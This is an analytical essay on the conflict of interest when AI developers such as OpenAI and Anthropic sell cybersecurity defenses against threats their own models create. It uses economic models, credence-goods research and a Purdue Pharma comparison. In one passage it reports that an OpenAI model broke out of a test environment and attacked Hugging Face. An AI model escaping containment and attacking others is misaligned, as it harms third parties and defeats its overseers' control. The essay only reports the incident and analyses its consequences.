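# Conflicts of interest when AI developers supply defenses against their own models

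## What the conflict of interest is and where it appears

Several companies that train and release artificial intelligence (AI) models also sell or give away protection against harms that such models make possible. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both build models that can find weaknesses in software and offer services meant to find those weaknesses before attackers do. A company that makes the model behind a threat and also supplies a defense against that threat is a dual supplier. This arrangement has merit because the people who built a model often know best what it can do and how to guard against it. But it also gives the developer a financial stake in how dangerous other people believe AI models to be.

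That stake creates a conflict of interest. The term has a narrower and milder meaning in the ethics literature than in everyday speech, where people often use it as an accusation.

### The meaning of the term

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson gave an influential definition of a conflict of interest in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). He described it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research.

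In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government on health, drew on this work for its own definition. The committee's definition, given in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, is "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of undue influence on actions as well as judgments. Because this definition requires only a risk, a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest actually sways anyone, and finding one is a judgment about the situation, not the person in it. A secondary interest such as earning money is legitimate, within limits, and becomes objectionable only when it outweighs the primary interest in a decision. Policies concentrate on money mainly because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship.

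Outsiders can rarely establish the motives behind a decision, and an institution's motives are usually harder to see than an individual's. The committee therefore thought that the usual reply to a charge of conflict of interest, "I would never let money affect my decisions", missed the point. A better reply is to ask critics to judge the decision itself and ignore the finances. But many people who depend on a decision cannot assess it, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Many decisions also have plausible reasons on each side, so whether people accept them depends on whether they trust whoever made them. The same problems apply to a warning about a new AI model, which outsiders often have to act on before they can test it.

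The fit with AI companies is also looser because doctors accept, as part of the job, that the patient comes first, and a software company has made no such promise to its customers. The legal scholar Marc Rodwin objects in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* that "conflict of interest" had a clear and agreed meaning in law and public policy long before Thompson and the Institute of Medicine set out to explain it. In law, the term typically applies to someone, such as a trustee or lawyer, who owes another person loyalty and has a private reason to fall short of it. On that strict reading, a vendor bargaining at arm's length would seldom have a conflict of interest.

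The broader sense is still useful because developers do more than sell. They also tell governments and the public what their models can do, and others plan around what they hear. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) explicitly accepts a public responsibility, saying that private innovators have an important responsibility to help meet the threat and that the company takes it seriously. The primary interest, then, is an accurate account of the threat and of what will reduce it, and the secondary interest is revenue from defenses. The term adds little where nobody relies on the developer's judgment, as with an advertisement that every reader recognizes as one.

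Finding a conflict of interest does not settle what to do about it. Writing about public officials, Fung and Thompson point out that regulators can miss cases that need a rule, but can also treat harmless cases as conflicts, typically because they discount the harm a prohibition does. A ban on developers selling security tools could do such harm if it kept the best tools from the people defending hospitals and power grids.

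### Four roles

Protecting people from AI-enabled harm involves four jobs: making the model, warning about the threat, selling the defense, and judging whether the defense works. One firm may do all four, or several firms may divide them.

Suppose a water utility is deciding how much to spend on securing its computers. In the simplest case, a government agency warns it about a new AI model, a security firm sells it a scanner, and an independent laboratory tests the scanner. The model's developer gains nothing from the purchase. The utility may well be better informed if the developer issues the warning instead, because the developer learns what the model can do before anyone else. The warning is also more credible because an alarming account of its own product could expose the developer to regulation or lawsuits. It becomes less credible if the developer also sells the scanner, since the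 warning may then bring in customers. If the developer also supplies the only test results, the utility is relying on a company that profits from the sale to tell it that the danger is real, that it needs this product, and that the product works. These claims may all be true, but the utility has no independent way to check them.

OpenAI, which had security products to sell, held the first three roles in August 2026. One of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Gizmodo's *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI*. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the incident "a watershed moment for cybersecurity" and set out steps for other organizations to take. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that on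 August 26 the company conceded it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. A day later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

None of this makes the warning wrong. Gizmodo, which joked about the irony, conceded that Brockman might be right about AI attackers outpacing human defenders. The signatories also gave advice that requires no purchase from an AI company. In the text that OpenAI published, they told every organization to make security an immediate priority for its leaders and to fix its highest-risk weaknesses, and they called for tools, funding and hands-on help for critical infrastructure with small budgets. Still, the episode shows how hard it is for an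 outsider to tell public service from a sales pitch when both come from one company in the same month.

The fourth role is less settled. Anthropic gives participating open-source projects a free scanner whose reports no person checks first, and it cautions that some may be inaccurate, according to EconoTimes' *AI Firms Build Cybersecurity Businesses as Model Risks Grow* (2026). The volunteers who maintain the software have to decide which reports deserve action, which keeps the judging outside the developer but gives the volunteers extra work they did not ask for. OpenAI argues that reporting a flaw protects nobody unless someone also confirms the problem, tests a repair and gets it installed. It is investing with partners in those later steps. This is probably more useful to a small organization, but it brings the supplier closer to judging its own work.

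### Safeguards and defenses

The conflict of interest arises from defenses rather than safeguards. Safeguards are measures inside or around a developer's own model that stop it from doing harm, such as training it to refuse requests for attack code or watching accounts for signs of misuse. People expect the developer to supply these, and the developer pays for them as part of selling the model. Defenses are products or services that the developer sells or gives to other people so they can protect themselves. OpenAI's cybersecurity plan lists supporting defenders and strengthening safeguards as separate efforts.

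The conflict of interest attaches mainly to defenses, because a developer that sells them earns money for as long as the danger lasts. Building a better safeguard reduces the danger at the developer's own expense. But even a safeguard that works perfectly protects only against misuse of the model it is built into. Brockman's post refers to AI models "developed around the world", and a refusal trained into an OpenAI model will not restrain an attacker who uses someone else's. A hospital needs protection from attacks that use any of these models. This is one of the better arguments for developers selling defenses, and it also means that a dual supplier creates only part of the threat it sells against.

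Some safety measures also have commercial effects. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI launched a defensive security model, GPT-6 Cyber, in November 2026 and at first limited it to a small number of approved customers because it could strengthen attacks if misused. The approval process is a safeguard, but it also determines who may buy the model.

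Developers supply defenses of roughly three kinds:

- Security tools search software and networks for weaknesses and help to repair them; Anthropic's Claude Security, for instance, examines a customer's code, ranks the possible flaws and helps to write the fixes.
- Detectors estimate whether a piece of text, an image or a recording came from an AI model, in some cases by looking for a watermark, a statistical signal that the developer put there for the purpose.
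- Evaluation services test AI models for dangerous abilities or failures, and their results inform decisions about whether a model is safe to release or use.

### How much money is involved

AI developers expect to make money from security tools. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic identified cybersecurity as a near-term opportunity in its October 26, 2026 filing for a public share offering. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that a model's ability to find weaknesses can also be used to exploit them. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, expects cybersecurity to become a "huge business" for the company within two years, a remark that EconoTimes attributes to The Economist. By November, Friar and Brockman had told an interviewer that security would be a bigger opportunity for OpenAI than coding, according to 格隆汇's *OpenAI总裁：网络安全业务的规模可能超过编程业务* (2026). OpenAI has also advertised a job,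 *GTM Cyber Security Leader*, to lead sales teams in "building and scaling OpenAI's cybersecurity business".

Firm figures are scarce. *AI Labs Could Earn $50 Billion From Cyber Defense in 2027* (Faisal, 2026) reports a forecast by the research company SemiAnalysis that the leading developers will together earn more than $50 billion from cyber defense in 2027. For comparison, Faisal puts Anthropic's revenue from all its products at $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and OpenAI's target for the whole of 2027 at $105 billion. SemiAnalysis also said that several contracts are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars each. It got this information from the developers' investor relations staff, whose job is to attract investors, so the forecast is better read as a sign of ambition than as a measurement.

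There are reasons to expect less revenue from security. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, found it unclear in September how much security could earn the large developers. One company founder told them that many of the flaws these tools catch are in older systems, so spending may jump while companies clean up old code and then fall. Customers do seem to like the products. Erik Bernhardsson, a co-founder of the computing company Modal, said the company uses the models to partly replace expensive outside consultants, and another founder said that continuous security monitoring had only now become worth paying for. A business of uncertain size can still shape decisions if the people running it expect it to be large.

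Critics worry about where the demand for these defenses comes from. In *Anthropic Promises to Send the Market for Anti-Virus Software Booming*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) responds to Anthropic's filing with a comparison to antivirus software, which became necessary only with the internet. Baker expects AI-assisted hacking to force businesses and governments to spend enormous sums on security, and suggests that the AI industry may be counting on this for part of its revenue. The comparison shows well how a technology can create a market for protection against itself. It fits dual suppliers less well, because most of the companies that sold antivirus software did not build the internet.

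### Disclosure and price

Does the prospect of selling defenses distort what developers disclose about the dangers of their models, what they charge for protection, or whom they supply?

It is easy to find a commercial motive for a developer's disclosures, but the motive proves little. Dotan and colleagues observe that a climate of panic helps sell security tools even if OpenAI raised the alarm over Hugging Face out of genuine concern. Sincere and self-serving warnings can use the same words, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as what the developer left out or whether outside testers reached the same result.

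Pricing security is difficult because it is close to a credence good, a type of good that economists have studied in car repair and medicine. The seller of a credence good knows better than the buyer how much the buyer needs, even after the purchase. A company that buys a scanner and suffers no successful attack cannot easily tell whether the scanner protected it or nobody tried to attack.

Expert advice conflicts even before a company buys a defense. The headline of Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) goes against the developers' pitch, and the article cites figures from the telecommunications company Verizon that help explain why a smaller firm might hesitate. At least one in five cyber incidents in the previous year targeted a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and in about a quarter of those attacks the hacker exploited a system vulnerability,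 the kind of weakness that advanced models are good at finding. The other three quarters began some other way, and a scanner that finds flaws in code may do little about them. A small company can't judge what the scanner is worth until it knows which sort of attack it is likely to face, and the firm offering to tell it may also be selling the scanner.

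## How selling the defense changes a developer's incentives

A developer that sells defenses loses some of that business when it makes its own AI models safer. How much this matters depends on what the developer earns from defenses, what it pays when attacks succeed, and how much better its defenses are than anyone else's. A small economic model can illustrate how these factors work against each other, but its numbers are invented, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the incentives at any real company.

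### A worked example

Let T be the harm a new AI model could do without any precautions. The developer can use safeguards to remove a share s of that harm at the source, at a cost of ks²/2, where a higher k means more expensive safeguards. Because s is squared, the first safeguards are cheap and each further one costs more. A defense then blocks a share d of the remaining harm, leaving T(1 − s)(1 − d).

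If the developer sells the defense, it captures as revenue a fraction α of the loss that the defense prevents. It also pays a share λ of the harm that still occurs, through lawsuits, fines or compensation. Its profit from all this is

αdT(1 − s) − λ(1 − d)T(1 − s) − ks²/2.

The developer does best at the point where a little more safeguarding would cost exactly as much as it brings in. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

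s = T[λ(1 − d) − αd]/k,

or zero if the bracket is negative. Society as a whole bears all of the harm that gets through, plus the cost of the safeguards. The price of the defense drops out, because one party's payment is another's income. The total cost to society is lowest at

s* = T(1 − d)/k.

The developer falls short of this for two reasons. It bears only part of the harm, whether or not it sells the defense. Selling the defense subtracts a further αd, because customers will not pay to stop a danger that the developer has already removed.

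Suppose T and k are both 100, the defense blocks 60% of the remaining harm, and the developer pays for half of what gets through (λ = 0.5) and captures 30% of the losses prevented (α = 0.3). If the developer leaves one unit of harm in place, the defense blocks 0.6 of it, which earns the developer 0.18, and the other 0.4 gets through, which costs the developer 0.20. Removing that unit is therefore worth only 0.02 to the developer, although it is worth 0.40 to society. With these numbers, the cost of removing one more unit equals the share of harm already removed, so the developer stops after removing 2% of the harm. It would remove 20% if it gave the defense away, and the best level for society is 40%.

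Even the 0.02 disappears if the developer captures more than a third of the losses prevented, or if the defense blocks more than 0.625 of the remaining harm. Liability only partly corrects the incentive. A developer that had to pay for all of the harm that got through would remove the ideal 0.40 if it gave the defense away, but only 0.22 if it sold it.

Keeping developers out of the defense business can leave society worse off, because an independent seller may know less about the AI model and build a worse product. Suppose its defense blocks only 0.4 of the remaining harm. The developer now has no defense sales to protect and pays more for the harm that gets through, so it removes 0.30 at the source. The total cost to society is still higher, at 46.5 compared with 39.2 under the dual supplier.

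| Supplier of the defense | Share the defense blocks | Share removed at source | Harm that occurs | Cost of safeguards | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, paid | 0.6 | 0.02 | 39.2 | 0.02 | 39.2 |
| Developer, free | 0.6 | 0.20 | 32.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Independent seller | 0.4 | 0.30 | 42.0 | 4.5 | 46.5 |
| Best for society | 0.6 | 0.40 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 32.0 |

The independent seller is the better choice once its defense blocks about 0.52, even if the developer's defense blocks somewhat more. The same threshold applies to a developer that gives its defense away. But charging gives a developer more reason to build a good defense. In this example, it gains 0.8 for each extra unit of harm blocked if it is paid, and 0.5 if it is not. If giving its defense away led the developer to build one that blocked less than 0.52, society would be better off letting it charge.

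This calculation leaves out reputation. A developer whose AI model is repeatedly used in attacks may lose customers for its main products, which has the same effect as raising λ. If the developer lost 0.7 of the value of the harm that got through, rather than 0.5, a paid supplier would remove 0.10 at the source, five times as much as before. Reputation has this effect only when people can trace an attack to a particular AI model, which they often can't do.

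Rival security firms also affect the developer's incentives, because competition pushes prices down. If the developer could capture only 0.1 of the losses prevented, it would remove 0.14. Competition between AI models may have the opposite effect, since a developer that restricts its product can lose users to one that doesn't.

The biggest omission is that much of the threat comes from other firms' models. Suppose half of the 100 units come from those models and the developer's safeguards can't reduce them. The total cost is then 39.8 with a paid dual supplier and 56.6 with an independent seller that blocks 0.4. The independent seller now has to block about 0.59 to achieve a lower total cost than the dual supplier, which is almost as much as the developer blocks. When safeguards can remove less of the danger, weakening them does less damage, and the quality of the defense matters more.

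### Harm as a source of demand

The αd in the formula represents a company counting the harm from its own product as demand for another. For example, in 2014 and 2015 Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, considered selling drugs that treat opioid addiction, under the name Project Tango.

According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's amended complaint in a lawsuit against Purdue, the company's internal documents described opioids and addiction as "naturally linked" and proposed that Purdue become "an end-to-end pain provider". Staff estimated that the market of people addicted to opioids, measured in billions of dollars, had doubled between 2009 and 2014, and called it attractive, with a large unmet need. By February 2015 the plan was for a joint venture to sell the addiction medicine Suboxone. The team noted that 40 to 60 percent of patients would relapse after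 their first course and need the drug again, which would have brought repeat sales. Purdue dropped the project the next month. In 2016, the complaint adds, staff noted that the company could profit from government efforts to distribute Narcan, a drug that reverses overdoses.

Purdue Pharma (2019) replied that the state had cast ordinary due diligence in a negative light. The company said it had considered acquiring a drug that was already on the market but never bought it. It also said it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a version of OxyContin designed to deter abuse, which US regulators approved in 2010. That version was a safeguard, meaning a change to the risky product itself. According to the complaint, however, the crush-resistant pills were no less addictive.

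A complaint is one side's account, but these quotations come from Purdue's own files and are good evidence that people there saw addiction as a market. They are not evidence that Purdue weakened a safeguard to create patients for a treatment business. Purdue never had such a business, and the revenue from opioids already gave it a much larger reason to sell them. There was also a real unmet need for treatment, and people with an addiction might have benefited from another supplier.

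Victims of AI misuse may have less leverage over the model's developer than Purdue's victims had over Purdue. Purdue's painkillers harmed many of the people who took them, and patients and their doctors could switch to something else. The victims of an AI-enabled attack may never have used the AI model involved, in which case they have no business to take away from its developer.

### Buying what one cannot judge

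The worked example assumes that buyers know how much harm a defense will prevent. Usually they have to ask someone, often the seller, which makes security close to a credence good. Darby and Karni (1973) added this category to an existing list of types of goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Shoppers can inspect clothes before buying them and judge a wine after drinking it, but they may be unable to judge a car repair even after it is done.

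Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, set out the standard theory. A customer has either a minor problem or a major one and doesn't know which. An expert can find out, and can then supply a cheap treatment that fixes only minor problems or an expensive one that fixes both. The expert can cheat in three ways:

- Overtreatment means supplying the expensive treatment for a minor problem. A security firm would do this by selling round-the-clock monitoring to a company that needed one clean-up of old code.
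- Undertreatment means supplying the cheap treatment for a major problem, such as a quick scan for a hospital whose whole network needs rebuilding.
- Overcharging means supplying the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one, for instance by charging for an expert's review that only software carried out.

A car owner whose mechanic does unnecessary repairs is as satisfied as one whose mechanic does only what is needed, because the car runs either way. Owners notice a problem only when the mechanic does too little and the car breaks down again. Security buyers may not find out that they have too little protection until somebody attacks them.

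Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that ordinary market prices can keep experts honest under three conditions. First, customers must be equally likely to have the major problem and must value a solution equally. Second, a customer who accepts a diagnosis must be committed to having the same expert do the work, as tends to happen when a second diagnosis is expensive. Third, either the expert must be liable for a treatment that fails to fix the problem, or the customer must be able to check which treatment the expert supplied.

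When buyers can verify which service they received, a security firm's advice depends on its profit margins. Suppose a basic scan costs the firm 10 to provide and full monitoring costs 60. If it charges 15 and 90, it earns 5 on the scan and 30 on the monitoring, so it will recommend monitoring to everyone. If it charges 25 and 75, it earns 15 on either and has no reason to mislead anyone. Buyers who understand this can tell from the prices whether to trust the advice, which gives firms a reason to set equal margins. If buyers can't verify the service but the firm is liable for fixing the problem, it will charge one price for both services. It has to fix the problem whatever it is, and it gains nothing by exaggerating.

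AI security meets these conditions poorly. A hospital and a small shop face different risks and would lose different amounts in an attack. Margins are unlikely to be equal when the top tier of a software product costs little more to supply than the bottom one. Liability is hard to enforce because the customer would have to show that the attacker came in through a flaw the product should have caught. Verifiability is the easiest to arrange, since a customer can ask for records of what a scanner examined and found.

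Verifiability seems to help least in practice. Dulleck and Kerschbamer tested the theory with Matthias Sutter in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, a laboratory experiment in which buyers and sellers traded over 16 rounds. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, report that the market worked much better when sellers were liable, but hardly better when buyers could verify what they had received. Later work attributed this to differences in how sellers feel about their customers. When margins are equal, a seller earns the same from honest advice as from bad advice, so a little envy or spite is enough to make the seller advise badly. A warranty does not depend on the seller's goodwill. If the same holds for AI defenses, a developer's promise to pay when its product fails would be worth more to customers than a detailed log.

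Chiu and Karni (2020) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*. They modeled customers who differ in patience and in how burdensome they find shopping around, and who can't assess the service they need before or after buying it. They found no equilibrium without fraud. These customers resemble buyers of security tools more closely than Dulleck and Kerschbamer's identical customers do.

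### How often experts cheat

Taxi rides are convenient for measuring cheating because a map shows which route the driver should have taken. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (*What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, 2013) ran a field experiment in Athens to see whether drivers treat passengers differently according to what the passengers seem to know. Five undercover passengers took 348 rides on 16 routes (Balafoutas, *Don't get taken for a ride*, 2013). They traveled in groups of three, leaving one after another for the same destination in separate taxis. One named the destination in Greek and said nothing more. Another also spoke Greek but added that he did not know the city. The third said the same in English, which suggested that he did not know the Greek fare rules either.

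In an early version of the paper, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) explain that each passenger carried a hidden satellite logger, which let the researchers calculate the length of any detour and the correct fare for the distance driven. Drivers had good reason to take detours, since a daytime minute spent on one earned them about €0.37 after fuel, compared with €0.16 for a minute stuck in traffic.

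Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that about 45 percent of the taxi drivers took at least a short detour and 11 percent overcharged. Detours were about twice as long for passengers who said they did not know the city as for locals. Overcharging rose from 6 percent to 22 percent when the passenger also seemed not to know the fare rules. So drivers cheated mostly on what passengers could not check. Still, most gave honest service at the correct price, even though they would rarely have been caught.

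Cheating should be rarer in security contracts than in taxi rides, because buyers often renew the contracts and large companies employ people who can question a sales pitch. But unlike a taxi driver, who doesn't lay out the streets, a dual supplier helps determine how much danger its customers face. Credence goods theory generally treats the customer's problem as given and covers only whether the expert describes it honestly.

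Computer repair is closer to AI security, and Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe two field experiments on it. In Germany, undercover customers who suggested the correct fault to the repair shop paid about the same as those who suggested none, but those who suggested a wrong one paid about double. A company that has read alarming news about AI and asks for protection against the wrong kind of attack could overpay in the same way. In Austria, the average bill was about €70, and it rose by more than 80 percent when the shop learned that an insurer would pay.

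### The case for buying from the developer

The best argument for dual supply is that the developer knows more, because it can run its model without safeguards and it sees how people try to misuse the model across many accounts. Credence goods theory gives this argument some support. Having different experts diagnose and treat removes the reason to lie, but Balafoutas and Kerschbamer note that this separation suits some markets better than others. It works well for medicines, where prescribing and selling are easily split. In car repair or surgery, much of the diagnostic work also serves the treatment, so a split is more likely to replace one inefficiency with another.

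Finding and fixing software flaws seems more like car repair, because whoever works out how an attack gets through code has done much of the work of closing the gap. Studying an AI model's abilities is easier to separate from selling a scanner, because the developer can share what it learns in writing. In the worked example, an independent seller that blocked 0.4 would need to reach only 0.52 to be the better choice, and early access to the AI model might be enough to get it there. The developer's superior knowledge is therefore a stronger reason to involve it than to make it the seller. The case for making it the seller is stronger when the knowledge is too dangerous to share widely, such as a method for breaking into many systems at once.

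A developer's special knowledge is mostly about its own AI models, but selling defenses against those models gives it a reason to neglect their safeguards. The conflict of interest is milder when attacks use a rival's model, but the developer then has less of an advantage over an ordinary security firm. Its remaining advantage is access to powerful AI models and experience in using them, at least some of which an outside firm can buy.

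A second argument is that whoever creates a risk should pay to reduce it, which environmental policy calls the polluter-pays principle. A hospital did not ask for AI models that can find flaws in its software, and it seems unfair to leave it to face them alone. This is a good reason to expect developers to supply defenses, but it does little to justify letting them profit, because the potential victim pays when a developer sells a defense. The principle calls for a defense that is free or sold at cost, or for a larger λ. Developers can fairly answer that charging for protection against other firms' AI models is ordinary business.

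Making the creator of a risk pay can take a large legal settlement, as it did with Purdue. Purdue Pharma (2025) said that under its bankruptcy plan a successor company, Knoa Pharma, would provide millions of doses of addiction treatments and overdose-reversal medicines "at no profit". Purdue ceased operations on May 1, 2026 and re-emerged as a nonprofit focused on treating opioid addiction, according to NTD's *Purdue Pharma Dissolves in Bankruptcy, Names Board of Nonprofit Successor* (2026). It took a $7.4 billion settlement to create this successor, which does much the same work that Project Tango proposed but without the profit motive. By contrast, a developer that gives a defense away by choice, as Anthropic does with its scanner for open-source projects, can later decide to charge for it.

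## Security products sold by the makers of hacking-capable models

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each built a line of security products around AI models that could break into computers. Anthropic found this ability in testing, withheld the model from the public, gave selected partners subsidized access, and then sold the results to ordinary business customers. OpenAI took similar steps but offered a larger subsidy and sold more actively. Most of these steps have a good safety reason and also help build a market, so the sequence alone doesn't show which motive mattered more.

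### Anthropic's path from Mythos to Claude Security

According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that its models' ability to find software flaws was "dual use", meaning it could help attackers as well as defenders. The company wanted defenders to get the tools first.

Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, made the problem more pressing. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, a post on Anthropic's research site, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) said that in internal testing they were more worried by the model's ability to turn a flaw into a working piece of an attack, and to join several pieces into a complete one, than by its ability to find flaws. They gave this as one of the main reasons for not releasing it to everyone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and also found a step up from earlier models.

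Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 in *Project Glasswing* (2026), along with a plan to use the model for defense. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another went unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, even though automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times.

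Anthropic gave model access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, they would pay by the amount of text the model processed. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups, which can spend it on whatever they need most, such as another company's scanner or a developer to write fixes. The credits, by contrast, work only on Anthropic's models and cost Anthropic no more than it takes to run those models.

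The credits were still valuable to the partners. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software within a month. In June the company added about 150 organizations, many of them in power, water and health care, in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It estimated that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

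Meanwhile, Anthropic had opened a paid product to a much wider group. Companies with its Enterprise plan could use the Claude Security scanner, which at first ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale. In *Claude Security is now in public beta*, Anthropic warned that the next generation of models would be particularly effective at exploiting flaws and urged organizations to act now.

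In August the company moved these scans to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that the greatest danger comes from direct access, which lets an attacker try to steer the model toward harmful work. A customer who receives only a list of flaws and suggested repairs has much less to misuse. This argument is reasonable, although a list of unrepaired flaws would still help anyone who stole it. It also suits a company that sells finished products. For most organizations, which could not use Mythos 5 freely themselves, buying Claude Security became the simplest way to use the model for security work.

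Anthropic says that thousands of organizations have used Claude Security to find more than a million flaws since April. KIberblick's *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (2026) cautions that nobody has independently checked this number. When it launched a wider security program in October, Anthropic (2026) admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The new program includes on-site engineers for operators of power grids and water systems.

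### OpenAI's Daybreak and the electric utilities

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which gives approved defenders access to AI models for security work. Daybreak Blue uses the company's ordinary models for common defensive tasks. Daybreak Red offers specialized models for more sensitive work, such as penetration testing, in which a security team, with the owner's permission, attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

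In June OpenAI added Codex Security and a cyber-focused model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to its Daybreak program, according to *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools* (Millares, 2026). OpenAI also started Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to help open-source projects fix their flaws. ITPro reported that more than 30 projects had signed up, including the programming language Python. By September, 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak.

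On September 3 OpenAI announced a $1 billion commitment in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), which described it mostly as subsidized access to OpenAI's models, along with training and technical help. It listed water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments and small banks among its priorities. The same announcement said that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread in the coming months, which "puts every organization on notice", and invited eligible organizations to apply.

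Six days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met executives from Duke Energy, Exelon and other large power companies in Colorado Springs. *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense* (Mak, 2026) described the conversation based on OpenAI's account. Altman told the executives how the company was trying to stop people from misusing its most advanced models against the grid, and discussed working with them to strengthen their defenses through Daybreak, which OpenAI sells. The executives heard about both the safeguards and the product from a person with an interest in the sale. The talks with utilities had begun on July 20 and continued as more details emerged about the role of OpenAI's own models in the Hugging Face attack.

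Regulators often limit which costs utilities can pass on to households. John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of global energy policy, told Mak that utilities "cannot decide to spend a lot of money on technology" in the way that big banks can. A subsidy temporarily removes this obstacle, but OpenAI wants customers to use up the $1 billion within six months, or by about March 2027. A utility that has built its security routine around Daybreak by then may have to pay for it, switch to another tool or go without. If it pays and its regulator lets it pass on the cost, households will pay through their electricity bills.

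The subsidy could still do lasting good, because repairs remain in place after the credits run out. After attacks on US water systems earlier in the year, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, model access and technical help. It says teams used this support to find flaws and confirm repairs while the water kept running. A small water utility with no security staff has little to lose from such an offer, provided it can use the results without the tool.

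### What the products do

With Claude Security, a customer's security team chooses which parts of its code to scan, and the model reads them and traces how data moves between parts of the program. Older scanners mostly search for known patterns of bad code. Claude Security reads for meaning, so it can catch logic errors, such as a page that checks who a user is but not what that user may see. A second stage re-examines each suspected flaw to weed out false alarms. The team then receives a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, its severity, the model's confidence in the finding and a proposed repair, which a person must approve.

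An update on October 21 made Claude Security's scanning continuous. According to *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (Pogorelec, 2026), the product first scans everything, then keeps scanning changes according to their risk and complexity. It also writes a threat model, a description of who might attack the software and how. Customers can edit the threat model, and later scans use it to judge which flaws matter. Nathan Hunstad, director of security at the compliance company Vanta, said the results matched his team's priorities once they had added their own risk policy.

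This is close to the credence-good problem. Claude Security helps describe the danger a customer faces and determines how much scanning each change needs, and Anthropic charged by usage for the Mythos 5 scans when it introduced them in August. A mechanic who bills by the hour and decides how many hours to work has the same incentive to do too much. The incentive does not show that Anthropic scans more than it should, and customers can reduce their bills by editing the threat model or narrowing the scan. But they need expertise to know what they can safely leave out, and customers with the least expertise need the product most.

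A model can also overstate how serious a flaw is. Anthropic's May update gives unusually good evidence on this because it compares the model's ratings with human reviewers' conclusions. Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 flaws high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases, examined 1,752 of these.

| What the reviewers concluded | Flaws | Share |
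|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical in severity | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less serious | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not a valid flaw | 165 | 9.4% |

Nine in ten of the findings were real, a strong result for software working with little human help. But more than a third were either false or less urgent than the model had estimated, so a company that relied on the ratings alone would have rushed to fix hundreds of problems that could wait. Claude Security may do better because it works from a threat model and uses newer models, but few of its customers can have six security firms check the findings.

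Finding flaws has also become much easier than fixing them. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had repaired 75. The number repaired was low partly because most reports were recent and the usual deadline for a repair is 90 days. Some of the maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to slow down. But the backlog grew, and in October Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the total at more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The free scanner Anthropic launched that day avoids the wait for review by sending reports straight to maintainers who ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*).

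Business customers can change their own code without waiting for a volunteer. In Claude Security's first three weeks, customers used Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws. AI developers can therefore help with the real shortage of people who can write and test repairs, but every scan also creates more of the work that these developers sell tools to do.

### Security firms that depend on the developers

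A buyer who is uneasy about the conflict of interest might go to an established security company instead, but that company may well be paying a developer too. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the best-known security firms, both build Anthropic's models into their products and are partners in OpenAI's program. The consulting firms Accenture and PwC also work with both developers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a partner uses the model on the customer's behalf and the customer has no direct access to it. By September, OpenAI's partners were offering more than 35 products and services that used its models.

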